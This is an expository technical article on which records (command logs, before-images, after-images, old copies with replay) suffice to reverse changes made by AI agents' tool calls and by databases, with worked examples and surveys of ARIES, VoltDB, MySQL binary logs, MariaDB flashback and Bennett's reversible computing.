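# Before-images and command logs: what must be recorded to reverse a change

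## The two kinds of record and the terms needed to compare them

Software that changes data can keep two kinds of record. A command log lists the operations a program issued, in order, with their arguments. A before-image is a copy of the affected data, saved just before a write. If a program deletes a customer from a database, the command log holds a line such as "delete customer 7823", while the before-image holds the customer's full entry, including the phone number.

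The command log is enough to show that a deletion took place, but usually not enough to restore the deleted customer's data. Database engineers have dealt with this problem for decades, as have the programmers who build the undo function of text editors and drawing programs. AI agents have raised it again, because they edit files, update databases and operate online services on people's behalf and make some mistakes. In all these settings, the question is which record is enough to reverse which change, and what resources that requires.

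State is the data that a system holds at a given moment: the rows of a database, the contents of files, the settings of an online service. A write is an operation that changes state, and a read is one that leaves it unchanged. What counts as state is partly a choice. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested procedures for reversing the changes that agents' tools make. For the database SQLite, they compared the tables' definitions and rows and ignored the layout of the file on disk. For the version-control system Git, they compared the tip of the branch, the staged and working files, and the markers of an unfinished merge, and ignored Git's internal history of where branches had pointed. Whether an undo is exact depends on what counts as state. An undo that is exact by these definitions can still leave different bytes on the disk, though most users would not mind.

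Writes also differ in whether they depend on the old data. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for running several agents on the same data at once, separates blind writes from read-modify-writes. A blind write sets a value without regard to the one it replaces, as when a program overwrites a setting or deletes an entry. A read-modify-write builds on what was there, as when a program appends a line to a list. The paper's usual test is whether repeating the write changes the result. Running a blind write twice has the same effect as running it once, while appending a line twice leaves two lines.

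### Agents, tool calls and the Model Context Protocol

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reserves the word for systems whose model directs its own process and tool use, and uses "workflow" for systems that follow a path programmers set in code. A language model alone only turns input into output. To act, it needs a harness, the software around the model that carries out its tool calls. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the harness more broadly, to include what the model sees, where the system stores state, when execution stops and how the system recovers from failures. For example, the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it, according to *What makes a harness a harness* (2026).

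A tool call is a request in a fixed format that names a tool and gives its arguments. The model produces the call and the harness executes it. Lyu and colleagues describe tool calls as the only channel through which an agent observes or changes anything outside its own transcript. Because every call passes through the harness, it is a convenient place to keep records, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists logging every step among the harness's functions. Such a log records calls and their results, but it includes before-images only if someone built that in.

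Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language-model applications to outside data and services. A server offers tools, and a client inside the application calls them. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's page on tools, gives a sample exchange. The request contains the method `tools/call`, the tool name `get_weather` and one argument, the location "New York". The response contains a line of text with the temperature and a flag for errors. Saving all such requests produces a command log, and saving the responses too produces a command log with results. Neither message has to include the data that a write replaced. A server's developer may return the old value in the result, but a harness cannot count on it.

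Some logs record too little even to serve as command logs. In its July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026) began requiring clients to put the tool's name in a header of each web request, so that a gateway can route and authorise calls without opening the body. A gateway that logs only those headers records tool names, mostly without arguments.

### One contact, five calls, two logs

Suppose a small customer database caps credit at 100. Contact 7823 has the phone number "555-0100", the set of tags {vip} and a credit of 90. An agent now makes five calls.

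The agent first calls `set_phone(7823, "555-0199")`, which replaces the phone number. It then calls `add_credit(7823, 20)`, which would raise the credit to 110, but the cap limits it to 100. The call `add_tag(7823, "vip")` changes nothing, because the contact already has that tag. Next, `create_contact("Bo")` adds a new contact and returns its number, 9001. Finally, `delete_contact(7823)` removes the contact the agent started with.

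| Call | Command log | Before-image log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `set_phone(7823, "555-0199")` | contact 7823, phone: "555-0100" |
| 2 | `add_credit(7823, 20)` | contact 7823, credit: 90 |
| 3 | `add_tag(7823, "vip")` | contact 7823, tags: {vip} |
| 4 | `create_contact("Bo")` | contact 9001: does not exist |
| 5 | `delete_contact(7823)` | contact 7823, all of it: phone "555-0199", tags {vip}, credit 100 |

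The string "555-0100" occurs once in the table, in the right-hand column. A person who has only the command log can find out that the agent changed the phone number of contact 7823 and what it changed the number to, but cannot recover the old number. If the contact had started with the number "555-0142" and a credit of 15, the five entries on the left would be identical. Because different starting states can produce the same command log, a procedure that takes only that log as input cannot determine which state to restore.

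The before-images also have a gap, since the name "Bo" appears only on the left. Someone with only the before-images could remove contact 9001 but not recreate it.

Each before-image shows the data just before its own call, which is why the entry for the deletion has the new phone number and a credit of 100. Getting back to the start therefore means working from the bottom of the table to the top:

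1. Put contact 7823 back as it was before the deletion, assuming that the database accepts a contact under its old number.
2. Remove contact 9001.
3. Set the tags to {vip}.
4. Set the credit to 90.
5. Set the phone number to "555-0100".

The entry for `create_contact` records an absence, and the harness can fill in the number 9001 only after the call returns it.

The old phone number, "555-0100", might also survive in the agent's transcript. Lyu and colleagues point out that a transcript keeps the result of every read, so the number would be there if the agent looked the contact up before changing it. That would be luck, because `set_phone` works without a prior read. Even if the agent did read the contact, the number in the transcript would be out of date if a colleague had edited it between the agent's read and its write.

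One log can hold both kinds of record. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent that writes a log entry for each file it creates, modifies or deletes. Each entry contains the type of operation, the file's path, the time, an identifier, and the file's content before the operation. That earlier content is a before-image, and OpenDev's undo command depends on it.

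The vocabulary varies from paper to paper. *EvoUndo* (2026), a paper on agents that modify their own harness, uses "pre-state" for the old values and "witness" for what its method stores to reverse a change. It also compares an effect-scoped snapshot, which holds only the values that a change touches, with a full snapshot of the entire state. The right-hand column above is effect-scoped. Full snapshots would have required copying the whole customer database five times.

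### Undo, redo and the commit

Undo means removing the effect of a change. Redo means applying a logged change again after its effect was lost, for instance because the power failed before the data reached the disk. Redo can use an after-image, a stored copy of the affected data as it was just after a write. For the first call in the example, the after-image is the phone number "555-0199".

Stanford CS145's course page *UNDO and REDO* illustrates the pair with a ticket resale in which seat 42 passes from buyer ab12 to buyer zx198. The log keeps both names. The database writes ab12 back to undo the sale and writes zx198 again to redo it. SAP's manual for the MaxDB database, *How Databases Log Data Changes*, equates undo entries with before-images and redo entries with after-images. Some writes have only one of the two. In IBM's DB2, according to O'Reilly's *Logging*, inserting a row logs an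 after-image, deleting a row logs a before-image, and updating a row logs both. The contact example follows the same pattern, since there was no Bo before the creation and there is no contact 7823 after the deletion.

A command log can also be used for redo, which is why some databases keep one. *Adaptive Logging for Distributed In-memory Databases* (2015) describes the command log in H-Store, an in-memory database. Each entry contains a transaction's identifier, a timestamp, a pointer to the stored procedure that ran and the procedure's parameters. After a crash, the system loads its last saved copy of the data and reruns the procedures from there. An agent's log of tool calls looks much like H-Store's log, but there is often no saved copy to start from.

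A transaction is a group of operations that a database treats as one unit, so that either all of them take effect or none does. The commit makes the transaction final, after which the database preserves its changes even through a crash. Until the commit, the database can roll the transaction back. If the agent's five calls had formed one transaction and the deletion had failed, the database could have restored the old phone number from its own before-images, without help from the harness.

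This service normally stops at the commit. SAP says that before-images are for rolling back transactions that are not yet complete. Agents rarely work inside one open transaction, because their tasks take minutes or hours, and Lyu and colleagues observe that writes to the live systems agents act on take effect as soon as they execute. By the time anyone notices the wrong phone number, the write has long been final, and reversing it requires a before-image that someone kept for that purpose.

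### Inverse and compensation

An inverse is an operation that returns the affected data to exactly its earlier state. For the first call in the example, the inverse is `set_phone(7823, "555-0100")`. It uses the same tool the agent used, but the argument has to come from the before-image log. A command's own arguments are sometimes enough to construct its inverse, but often they are not. In *CoAgent*, every write registers its inverse before it executes. One example Lyu and colleagues give is `kubectl apply`, which sends a new configuration file to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run software in containers. Its inverse applies the configuration that the command replaced, so this inverse also combines a general-purpose command with a before-image.

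A compensation is a later action that offsets an effect without restoring the earlier state exactly. For example, a refund returns the customer's money, but the account then shows two payments where there had been none. The difference can be much smaller. When Waghmare and Sufi had a tool create an SQLite table with automatically numbered rows and then dropped the table, an empty internal bookkeeping table stayed behind. They therefore class the drop separately, as an action that leaves a limited difference the person responsible accepts, rather than as a restoration.

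Other authors distinguish "inverse" from "compensation" differently or not at all. *CoAgent* uses both terms for the same mechanism. *ARIES*, a 1992 paper on database recovery by Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, uses "compensation log record" for the entry that a database writes while it rolls a transaction back. This usage is unrelated to compensation in the sense of a refund.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration, and having the right record meets only the first. Someone must have recorded the prior state in full. Whoever performs the undo must already be able to write that state back without another person's intervention. And no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Suppose a delivery firm texted "555-0199" before anyone corrected the number. Writing back "555-0100" from the before-image log repairs the database, but the stranger at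 the other number has already read the message.

A before-image can take much more space than a command. The entry `delete_contact(7823)` takes twenty characters whether the contact has three fields or ten years of correspondence attached, but the before-image grows with the contact. The harness must also read the old data before each write, which a command log does not require. Databases that log for redo face a related trade-off. *Taurus* (2020), a paper on logging in in-memory databases, notes that commands typically take less room in the log than the changes they cause, so command logging can be much faster where disk bandwidth is the bottleneck. During recovery, however, the system has to execute the logged transactions again, one after another.

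## When a command can be reversed from its own arguments

The calls on contact 7823 showed that different starting states can leave identical command logs. But an undo procedure can usually read the current database as well as the log, and the two together are sometimes enough to recover the earlier state. If the credit had no cap, for example, a value of 110 after a call that added 20 would mean that it was 90 before the call.

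### The invertibility condition

To find out when this works, we can treat a command with arguments a as a function fₐ that maps the state s just before the call to the state t just after it, so t = fₐ(s). For `add_credit(7823, 20)`, the function raises contact 7823's credit by 20, but not above 100. The call may also return a result r, such as a new identifier or a success message.

The argument against relying on the log has four premises:

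1. The arguments and the earlier state together fix the new state and the result.
2. A procedure that undoes the call from the log has three inputs: the arguments a, the result r and the present state t.
3. Given the same inputs, the procedure restores the same state.
4. For some commands, two different earlier states lead to the same t and the same r.

For those commands, the procedure restores the same state in both cases, and that state is wrong in at least one of them. An undo from the log is therefore certain to be right only under the invertibility condition, which requires that a, r and t together leave exactly one possible earlier state.

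Premises 1 and 3 could be loosened without changing much. A command may depend on the clock or a random number, but that can only add to the earlier states that might have led to t. A procedure that guesses will sometimes be wrong.

Premise 2 further assumes that t is the state just after the call, which is false once a later write has changed the same data. It also leaves out anything kept elsewhere, such as an old copy of the database from which one could replay the log. Which earlier states are possible depends on the system's rules. If no contact could have had a credit above 80 before the call, the cap would never have taken effect, and subtracting 20 would always restore the earlier credit.

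When only one earlier state could have produced t and r, an undo procedure can in principle find it by running the command on every possible state until one produces them. In practice, this search may be infeasible. For example, encrypting a file in place with someone else's public key destroys no information, but nobody without the private key can recover the file.

### The five calls again

The premises are easier to judge on the contact example, taking each call against the state just after it.

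`set_phone(7823, "555-0199")` leaves the same present state whatever the old number was, and a result of "ok" adds nothing.

Subtracting 20 does not always reverse `add_credit(7823, 20)`, because credit is capped at 100. Here the credit went from 90 to 100, and subtracting 20 would give 80. If credits are whole numbers, every starting value from 80 to 100 ends at 100, so there are 21 possible earlier values. Had the credit ended at 95, it could only have started at 75, and subtracting 20 would restore it exactly. Whether the command can be reversed from its arguments therefore varies by contact. A result containing the new credit would not help, since that can already be read from the present state. A result containing the amount actually added, 10, would make the change reversible.

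`add_tag(7823, "vip")` changed nothing because the contact already had the tag, so removing the tag would take away something the agent never added. If the contact had started without the tag, removal would be correct, but the arguments and the present state would be the same.

`create_contact("Bo")` destroys no data, but its only argument is a name. If the database now holds three contacts called Bo, the name does not identify which one to remove, so reversing the command requires the identifier it returned, 9001.

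After `delete_contact(7823)` runs, the current state of the database shows only that there is no contact 7823. The deleted record could have held any phone number, tags and credit, so no one can work out the inverse later from the command and the current state. Lyu and colleagues make the same point about `DROP DATABASE`, which deletes an entire database, including the information needed to restore it.

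The records for the five calls fall into three grades. Each row of the table adds to the one above it, and in every row the undo procedure can also read the current state.

| What the log holds | What it can reverse |
|---|---|
| Arguments | `add_credit`, if the credit ended below 100 |
| Arguments and result | Also `create_contact`; `add_tag`, if the tool returns whether the tag was new; `add_credit` at the cap, if the tool returns the amount actually added |
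| Arguments, result and before-image | Also `set_phone` and `delete_contact` |

What must be recorded to reverse a call depends partly on what the developer made the tool return. `add_tag` needs a before-image if it returns only "ok", but not if it returns "tag already present" when that is the case.

### How many bits an undo needs

A before-image is enough to reverse a command, but it often stores more than necessary. Suppose n earlier states are consistent with the arguments, the result and the present state. The harness could number them from 0 to n − 1 and store only the number of the true one. This takes log₂(n) bits, rounded up, because k bits can distinguish 2ᵏ cases. With fewer bits, at least two states would share a record, and the undo procedure could not tell which one to restore.

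| Command, with a result of only "ok" | Earlier states that fit | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Add 5 to a counter that wraps around | 1 | 0 |
| `add_tag(7823, "vip")` | 2 | 1 |
| `add_credit(7823, 20)`, ending at 100 | 21 | 5 |
| `set_phone`, if all numbers have seven digits | 10,000,000 | 24 |
| Overwrite a 32-bit field | 4,294,967,296 | 32 |

A wrapping counter returns to 0 after its highest value, as a car's mileage counter does. If the highest value is 255, adding 5 to 253 gives 2, and subtracting 5 from 2 gives 253 again. Adding the same number to two different starting values always gives two different results, so the log only has to record the argument. The credit differs from the counter only because it stops at its highest value instead of wrapping.

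A plain text copy of the phone number "555-0100" takes eight characters, or 64 bits, but the minimum is 24. Few people would bother to eliminate the other 40. The minimum matters more for large data, and for commands where it is 0 or 1 bits.

Whether the contact already had the tag is a single bit, but recording it requires reading the contact before the write, unless the tool checks for the tag itself and returns the result.

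### Renames, rounding and conditions

Swapping the arguments of `mv draft.txt report.txt` reverses the rename if there was no `report.txt` before. If there was one, Unix systems usually replace it, and its contents are lost. In both cases the directory ends up with a `report.txt` that holds the draft, and the command normally prints nothing on success, so the user can't tell afterwards whether a file was replaced. A rename that refuses to overwrite avoids this problem because it succeeds only if the new name was free.

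Rounding merges states in a less visible way. Suppose a shop cuts its prices by 10% and rounds to the nearest cent, with half cents going up. An item at $10.05 and another at $10.06 both end at $9.05. Dividing $9.05 by 0.9 and rounding gives $10.06, which is wrong for the first item. One saved bit per item would be enough, because no more than two old prices ever lead to the same new one. Raising prices by 10% has no such problem. The new prices are further apart than the old ones, so no two of them coincide, and dividing by 1.1 and rounding always restores the old price. (Cutting the raised price by 10% does not: $100 becomes $110 and then $99.)

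Subtraction may not reverse addition when numbers have a fractional part. In the 64-bit format that most programs use, adding 10¹⁶ to 0.1 gives exactly 10¹⁶, and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0 instead of 0.1.

Some commands pick their targets by a condition instead of naming them. An example in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, is `UPDATE contacts SET region = 'North' WHERE region = 'Northeast'`. The log entry for this command contains the old value but not the list of contacts that had it, and those contacts now have the same region as the ones that were in the North all along. Databases commonly return the number of rows they changed, but that still leaves many possibilities. If 1,000 contacts are now in the North and the command changed 10 of them, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose the ten, so the missing information comes to about 78 bits, which a list of the ten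 identifiers would supply.

Running the opposite of such a command under the same condition can also fail. Suppose a command adds 5 to every credit below 50. A contact whose credit was 47 now has 52 and no longer meets the condition, so "subtract 5 from every credit below 50" skips it. The current value also doesn't distinguish that contact from one that had 52 from the start.

### Bennett's reversible computer

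The same condition determines whether a whole computer can run backwards. In *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, Bennett (1973) observes that ordinary computers cannot, because the function taking each state of the machine to the next has no single-valued inverse. He attributes this to erasing or overwriting data, and to reaching the same point in a program from several different places, after which the machine's state no longer shows which way it came.

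Bennett's interest was in physics. Rolf Landauer had argued that a computer must give off at least kT ln 2 of energy for each bit it throws away, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Bennett puts the minimum at roughly kT ln m per step for a computer in which an average of m states could have immediately preceded the present one. This is the bit count from above, log₂(m), multiplied by Landauer's minimum energy per bit. Bennett takes m to be about two for a typical computer, or one bit per operation.

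His remedy is to save the information the machine would otherwise discard. He takes a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed list of rules, and adds a second tape to record its history. The present state and the latest record must together determine the preceding state, which is the invertibility condition with a record added.

The machine records only the number of the rule it has just applied on the history tape. This resembles a command log, but it is enough to reverse the step because each rule specifies both the symbol the machine finds and the symbol it writes. The number of the rule "on finding a 1 in state 4, write a 0" therefore identifies the overwritten 1. The equivalent for the customer database would be a command such as "change the phone number from 555-0100 to 555-0199", which includes the before-image as an argument.

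Bennett's machine keeps one record for every step. It can clear these records from the tape without losing information, but only by copying its output to a blank tape and then running the entire computation backwards, which roughly doubles the number of steps. Long jobs can save space by running in segments, with a copy of the working memory at the start of each. For a job of v steps on s squares of memory, this reduces the temporary storage from v squares to 2√(vs) but doubles the time again. A job of a million steps on 100 squares would need 20,000 squares instead of a million, half for the history of the current segment and half for the copies.

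### Reverse computation in simulations

Bennett proved that any computation can be made reversible if one saves enough information, but programmers of large simulations wanted to save as little as possible. In an optimistic parallel simulation, many processors simulate different parts of a system, such as a telephone network, and each runs ahead without waiting for the others. If an event reaches a processor late, the processor has to roll back the events it processed too soon. The usual method was state-saving, which copies the state before each event, or at least the parts that the event changes. In *Efficient Optimistic Parallel Simulations Using Reverse Computation* (1999), Carothers, Perumalla and Fujimoto proposed running each event's operations backwards instead.

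The paper's first example is a network device with a queue that holds a limited number of data cells. The program tracks the length of the queue, the cells sent, the cells lost and a table of how many cells faced each delay. When a cell arrives and there is room, the program adds one to the table entry for the current queue length and then one to the length itself. When the queue is full, it adds one to the count of lost cells. Subtraction can undo these additions, so the program only needs one bit to record which branch it took. If the bit is 1, the reverse code subtracts one from the length and then one from the table entry for the new length. If the bit is 0, it subtracts one from the count of lost cells. A second bit does the same for departures. For a queue with room for 100 cells, copying the full state takes 103 machine words, while the two bits fit in one word.

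Carothers and colleagues call operations such as adding and subtracting constructive, since undoing them requires only the current values. Plain assignment and taking a remainder are destructive. From this they derive a storage cost for each kind of statement:

| Statement | Bits saved for undo |
|---|---|
| Constructive assignment, such as adding 5 | 0 |
| Choice between two branches | 1, plus the larger of the branches' own needs |
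| Choice among n branches | log₂(n), plus the largest of the branches' own needs |
| Destructive assignment to a variable of k bytes | 8k |
| Sequence of statements | The sum of the statements' needs |

The entry for a destructive assignment is as large as the old value, so in that case the method reverts to state-saving, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also lists multiplication and division as constructive but notes that zero and overflow need special treatment. Multiplying by zero, for instance, always gives zero, so the original number can't be recovered from the result.

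These figures are upper limits, because a computation can be reversible even if its steps are not. The paper's main case is random number generation, which simulations use constantly. A common type of generator multiplies a stored number by a constant and keeps the remainder after division by a prime. With the constant 3 and the prime 7, a stored 4 is multiplied to give 12, which leaves 5. Taking the remainder is destructive on its own, since 5, 12 and 19 all leave 5. But if the stored number always lies between 1 and 6, the six possible products leave six different remainders, so the whole step loses no information. Multiplying by 5 and taking the remainder again reverses the step, since 5 × 5 is 25, which leaves 4. The multiplier 5 is itself the remainder when 3⁵, or 243, is divided by 7. The generator in the paper combines four sequences like this one, each with a prime close to 2³¹, and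 running it backwards takes no more computation than running it forwards and doesn't require saving any bits.

Reversing an operation as a whole can also require less saved data than reversing each write. Rotating a list overwrites every position, so a log of old values may need an entry for each one, but rotating it back by the same amount restores the list without any saved values.

Reverse computation processed more than four times as many events per second as copying the whole state before every event when 16 processors simulated the queueing device, and more than five times as many when 15 processors simulated a mobile-phone network. Carothers and colleagues attribute the speedup to memory use, because without the copies the processors found the data they needed in their fast caches more often. Both models suited the method, since each event took little work and most of the operations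 to reverse were additions and subtractions. The researchers are unsure that the speedup would be as large for programs that do more work per event.

Reverse computation also has a disadvantage during rollback, because it has to undo every event in turn, starting with the last, whereas a program with saved copies can jump straight to the oldest state it wants. If a program overwrites the same variable many times, reverse computation can do worse than a log of old values, which can merge the overwrites and keep only the first old value. In the workshop version of the paper, Carothers and colleagues present reverse computation as a complement to state-saving and expect complex programs to need both.

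### Commands with an obvious opposite

One could object that these cases are unusual, since most everyday commands come in pairs, such as create and delete, add and remove, or lock and unlock. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, build on such pairs in a theory of how agents can adapt when a user changes a request midway. They call an action reversible if a second action can then return the world to exactly its earlier state. Their examples are creating and deleting a file, and setting and unsetting a flag.

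Zhai and colleagues' examples meet their own definition only in some states. Unsetting a flag undoes setting it only if the flag was unset before; otherwise it leaves the flag wrong, as with the tag on contact 7823. Deleting a file undoes its creation if the new file did not replace an older one. Creating a file almost never undoes a deletion, because it does not bring back the deleted contents. Zhai and colleagues list deleting unique data without a backup as irreversible, so they recognise that a saved copy can make a deletion reversible. But they classify each action before the run, and their experiments use simulated tools already labelled with a class, so the experiments do not test whether opposite actions exactly undo each other.

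There is also a general reason to distrust these pairs. A command that is safe to repeat cannot be reversed from its arguments and the present state alone, unless it never changes anything. Many everyday commands are safe to repeat, and Lyu and colleagues use this property as their test for blind writes. If such a command changes state s to a different state t, running it again leaves t unchanged, so the state before the command ran could have been either s or t.

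The program `patch` applies a list of changes to a file, and its `-R` option reverses them. According to the OpenBSD manual page, `-R` does not work with scripts for the editor `ed`, because they contain too little information to reconstruct the reverse operation. The POSIX manual page that Debian distributes includes the same restriction. An `ed` script is a command log, with entries such as `5,7d` for "delete lines 5 to 7". The formats that `patch` can reverse include the deleted lines, so `patch` only has to swap the old and new lines.

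A command's arguments often lack only a little of the information needed to reverse it. People mostly set flags that are unset, and one bit recording whether the flag was already set is enough to identify the exceptions. *Transactional Boosting* (Herlihy and Koskinen, 2007) describes a way to let data structures that several programs use at once take part in transactions. Put informally, the method requires every operation to have an inverse. A set of tags can meet that condition if adding a tag returns whether the tag was new. The inverse then removes the tag if it was new and does nothing otherwise.

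Using a command's result to work out how to reverse it is possible only if the result arrives. If an agent adds a tag and the connection drops before the result comes back, the harness may retry and receive "tag already present". If the harness logs only this second result, the log will show nothing to undo, although the first call added the tag. If the result of a `create_contact` call is lost, the first contact's identifier never reaches the log, and the retry may create a duplicate contact.

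## Undoing by restoring an old copy and replaying the command log

An operator can undo more commands with a command log if they also have an old copy of the data. They restore a copy from before the unwanted command, then rerun every command logged since that copy except the unwanted one. This method needs no inverse, so it works even for `delete_contact`.

Suppose the customer database has a nightly backup from just before the agent's five calls, and only the last call, the deletion, is a mistake. Restoring the backup and rerunning the first four calls brings the contact back with its new phone number and a credit of 100. Bo's entry is there too.

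Replay can give a better result than a before-image. Suppose the agent never deleted the contact, and its mistake was instead `add_credit(7823, 20)`, which raised the credit from 90 to the cap of 100. A colleague later added 5, which had no effect because of the cap. Restoring the before-image sets the credit back to 90, so the customer loses the colleague's 5. Replaying the day without the agent's call gives 95, the credit the customer would have had without the mistake.

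The backup is a before-image of the whole database, made once a night instead of before each write. An operator can do without the backup only if the log goes back to when the database was empty.

### What replay requires

Replaying a log without one of its commands gives the right result under five conditions:

1. There is an old copy from before the unwanted command. The copy must also be consistent, which means that it contains either all of a transaction's changes or none of them. Otherwise replay runs the whole transaction on data that already contains half of it.
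2. The log covers every writer. A harness usually logs only its own agent's calls. If a colleague corrected an address through the company's website that afternoon, restoring last night's backup erases the correction, and the harness's log cannot bring it back.
3. The commands are deterministic, so that each one does the same thing again when it starts from the same state. A command that uses a random number may not.
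4. Replay has no effects outside the database. If `create_contact` also sends a welcome email, Bo gets a second one.
5. The later commands still make sense without the missing one. Suppose the unwanted call is `create_contact("Bo")`, which used up the number 9001. A colleague then created Ann, who became contact 9002, and set the phone number of contact 9002. On replay Ann may become contact 9001. The logged command for contact 9002 then fails or, if someone else has received that number by then, changes the wrong person's phone number.

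Crash recovery does not depend on the fifth condition, because it repeats every command, but dropping a commit in Git does. Lecture notes from the University of Washington call this kind of undo selective replay and give `git rebase` as an example. A programmer can use that command to drop an old commit, and Git then reapplies the later ones. If a later commit edits lines that the dropped commit introduced, Git stops so that the programmer can resolve the conflict.

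### Command logging in main-memory databases

Some databases rely on replay every time they recover from a crash. A main-memory database keeps its working data in memory, where a power failure would erase it, so it writes a log to disk before it confirms each transaction. Because the transactions are very short, logging can take up a large part of the total time, which makes a compact log attractive.

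VoltDB, the commercial successor to H-Store, restores a snapshot and replays a command log, as H-Store does, according to VoltDB's *Command Logging and Recovery*. Malviya (2012) explains why this is safe in *Recovery Algorithms for In-memory OLTP Databases*. Applications register their procedures in advance, and each transaction is a call to one of them, so the procedure's name and a few parameters describe it fully. The database runs transactions one at a time on each part of the data and replays them in the same order. Its snapshots contain only committed changes.

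VoltDB does not use this log to undo anything. If a transaction fails partway, the database rolls it back with a separate undo log, which it keeps in memory and discards when the transaction ends.

Malviya measured the benefits and drawbacks of command logging by adding a second log to VoltDB, based on ARIES but adapted to main memory. In ARIES, the recovery method of Mohan and colleagues, the database logs the old and new values of the data it changes. Malviya compared this log with command logging and with no logging on an eight-core server, using two benchmarks. Voter simulates a telephone vote in which each transaction adds a single row. TPC-C simulates a business that takes and delivers orders, and one of its transactions can change many rows. Malviya, Weisberg and colleagues later presented the same approach in a conference paper, *Rethinking main memory OLTP recovery* (2014).

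| | Voter | TPC-C |
|---|---|---|
| Command log, per transaction | 55 bytes | 50 to 170 bytes |
| ARIES-style log, per transaction | 81 bytes | about 10 times the command log |
| Transactions per second with command logging | about 1.2 times ARIES-style | about 1.5 times ARIES-style |
| Speed of replay with command logging | about a fifth of ARIES-style | about two thirds of ARIES-style |

VoltDB ran almost as fast with command logging as with no log. The smaller log explains only part of why command logging was faster than ARIES-style logging. When Malviya cut the ARIES-style entries to at most 50 or 100 bytes per transaction, which made the log useless for recovery, throughput rose only slightly. Most of the remaining gap came from the processor time spent building the entries.

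Because replay repeats all the reads and calculations, VoltDB replayed commands in both benchmarks at about the highest speed at which it could run them in the first place. If it had been running at full speed for an hour since the last snapshot, it would need about another hour to recover. (These speeds leave out the time to read the log from disk. Reading added 30% to the ARIES-style replay on Voter and 8% on TPC-C, but less than 1% to command replay.)

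Malviya considers slow recovery acceptable because crashes happen once a week or less, and because another server with a copy of the data can take over in the meantime. That server doesn't help with a mistaken command, because it will have run the same command. An operator who discovers a mistake eight hours later may have to wait for the database to replay eight hours of commands, and new writes have to wait too or go into the log for replay.

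The result also depends on how long the commands take. When Malviya added 10 milliseconds of computation to every transaction, command logging was only 1 to 2% faster than the ARIES-style log, but its replay speed fell by orders of magnitude. An agent whose commands include compiling a program or processing a large file would gain little from the shorter log and would have to repeat that work during replay.

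Yao, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Logging*, tackle slow recovery in databases that run on many machines. They use a small example in which every transaction doubles one value and stores the result in another. With starting values of A = 3, B = 7, C = 4, D = 5 and G = 1, their four transactions produce these two logs:

| Transaction | Command log | ARIES-style log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | store 2 × A in B | B: old 7, new 6 |
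| 2 | store 2 × C in G | G: old 1, new 8 |
| 3 | store 2 × D in B | B: old 6, new 10 |
| 4 | store 2 × G in D | D: old 5, new 16 |

The machines can restore B, D and G independently from the right-hand column, because each entry gives the new value. If they use the left-hand column, transaction 4 has to wait for transaction 2, which produces the G it reads, and for transaction 3, which has to read the old D. In ordinary command logging, if one machine fails, all of them must roll back and replay the commands in order.

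In the example, the two records also give different results when someone undoes transaction 2. Restoring its before-image sets G back to 1 but leaves D at 16, which the database calculated from the unwanted G. Replaying the other three transactions gives G = 1 and D = 2, so replay also removes transaction 2's indirect effect on D.

Yao and colleagues speed up recovery by tracking which transactions use the same data. After a failure, the system reruns only the transactions it needs and runs unrelated ones in parallel. Some transactions still delay many others, so the system logs values instead of commands for those, up to a limit the user sets. Finding the best transactions to log this way is NP-hard (no known method solves large cases quickly). The system also has to choose before it knows which transactions will follow, so it estimates from earlier patterns of use. On H-Store, recovery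 was ten times as fast as with command logging alone, with a comparable number of transactions per second.

*Adaptive logging* (2017), a blog post about this work, points out that command logging requires commands without side effects. A stored procedure that only changes rows meets this requirement, but a tool call that places an order with a supplier does not.

### Statement logs and row logs in MySQL

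The MySQL database can produce either kind of record. It writes changes to a binary log, which other servers, called replicas, use to keep their copies of the data up to date. In statement format, the log contains the SQL statements, so it is a command log. In row format, it contains the changes to individual rows. If a statement moves 10,000 contacts from one region to another, the statement log gains one entry, while the row log describes 10,000 changes. The MySQL manual lists smaller logs as an advantage of statement format, along with auditing, which is possible because the log contains every statement that changed anything.

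The main disadvantage of a command log is that when another server reruns some statements, it may store different data from the original. The MySQL manual classes a statement as unsafe if it calls functions such as `RAND()`, which returns a random number, `UUID()`, which generates a new identifier, or `LOAD_FILE()`, which reads a file on the server.

The current time is a partial exception. MySQL saves a timestamp with the statement, and `NOW()` uses that timestamp during replay. In an example from Oracle's *MySQL 9.5 Reference Manual Including MySQL NDB Cluster 9.5*, `NOW()` would return 18:00 on a replica when it returns 12:00 on the original server, but both servers have 12:00 in their tables after replay. `SYSDATE()` is unsafe because it ignores the saved timestamp.

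A statement can also be unsafe without calling any such function. `DELETE FROM contacts WHERE region = 'North' LIMIT 10` deletes ten contacts in the North but does not specify which ten. The choice depends on how the server executes the query, and Oracle's *Replication and the Query Optimizer* warns that two servers may end up with different data. An operator who restores a backup and replays this statement runs the same risk, because the database may delete a different set of ten contacts.

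MariaDB's *Unsafe statements for statement based replication* explains that in the mixed format, the server logs safe statements as text and unsafe ones as row changes. (MariaDB is a separate database that grew out of MySQL's code.) Mixing the formats makes replay more reliable, but a statement that is safe to replay, such as one that overwrites a phone number, can still be impossible to reverse.

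### MariaDB's flashback

MariaDB has a tool that runs its binary log backwards. MariaDB's *Flashback* describes how the tool turns logged insertions into deletions and deletions into insertions, and swaps the before-image and after-image of each update. The database then executes the result as ordinary changes, without needing a backup.

Flashback works only with row format. Test output in a source-code commit by Song shows that a server with flashback switched on rejects statement format with a warning. Flashback also needs the setting `binlog_row_image`, which controls how much of each row the server logs, to be `FULL`. With `MINIMAL`, the entry for an update typically contains only the row's key and the new values, such as "contact 7823, phone 555-0199", which is the same information as in the `set_phone` command.

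The MariaDB server's `--flashback` startup option turns on the binary log and sets it to row format. In *mysqld --flashback option should set binlog_row_image=FULL*, Razzoli asked the developers to make the option set full row images too, since users could reasonably expect it to configure everything the feature needs.

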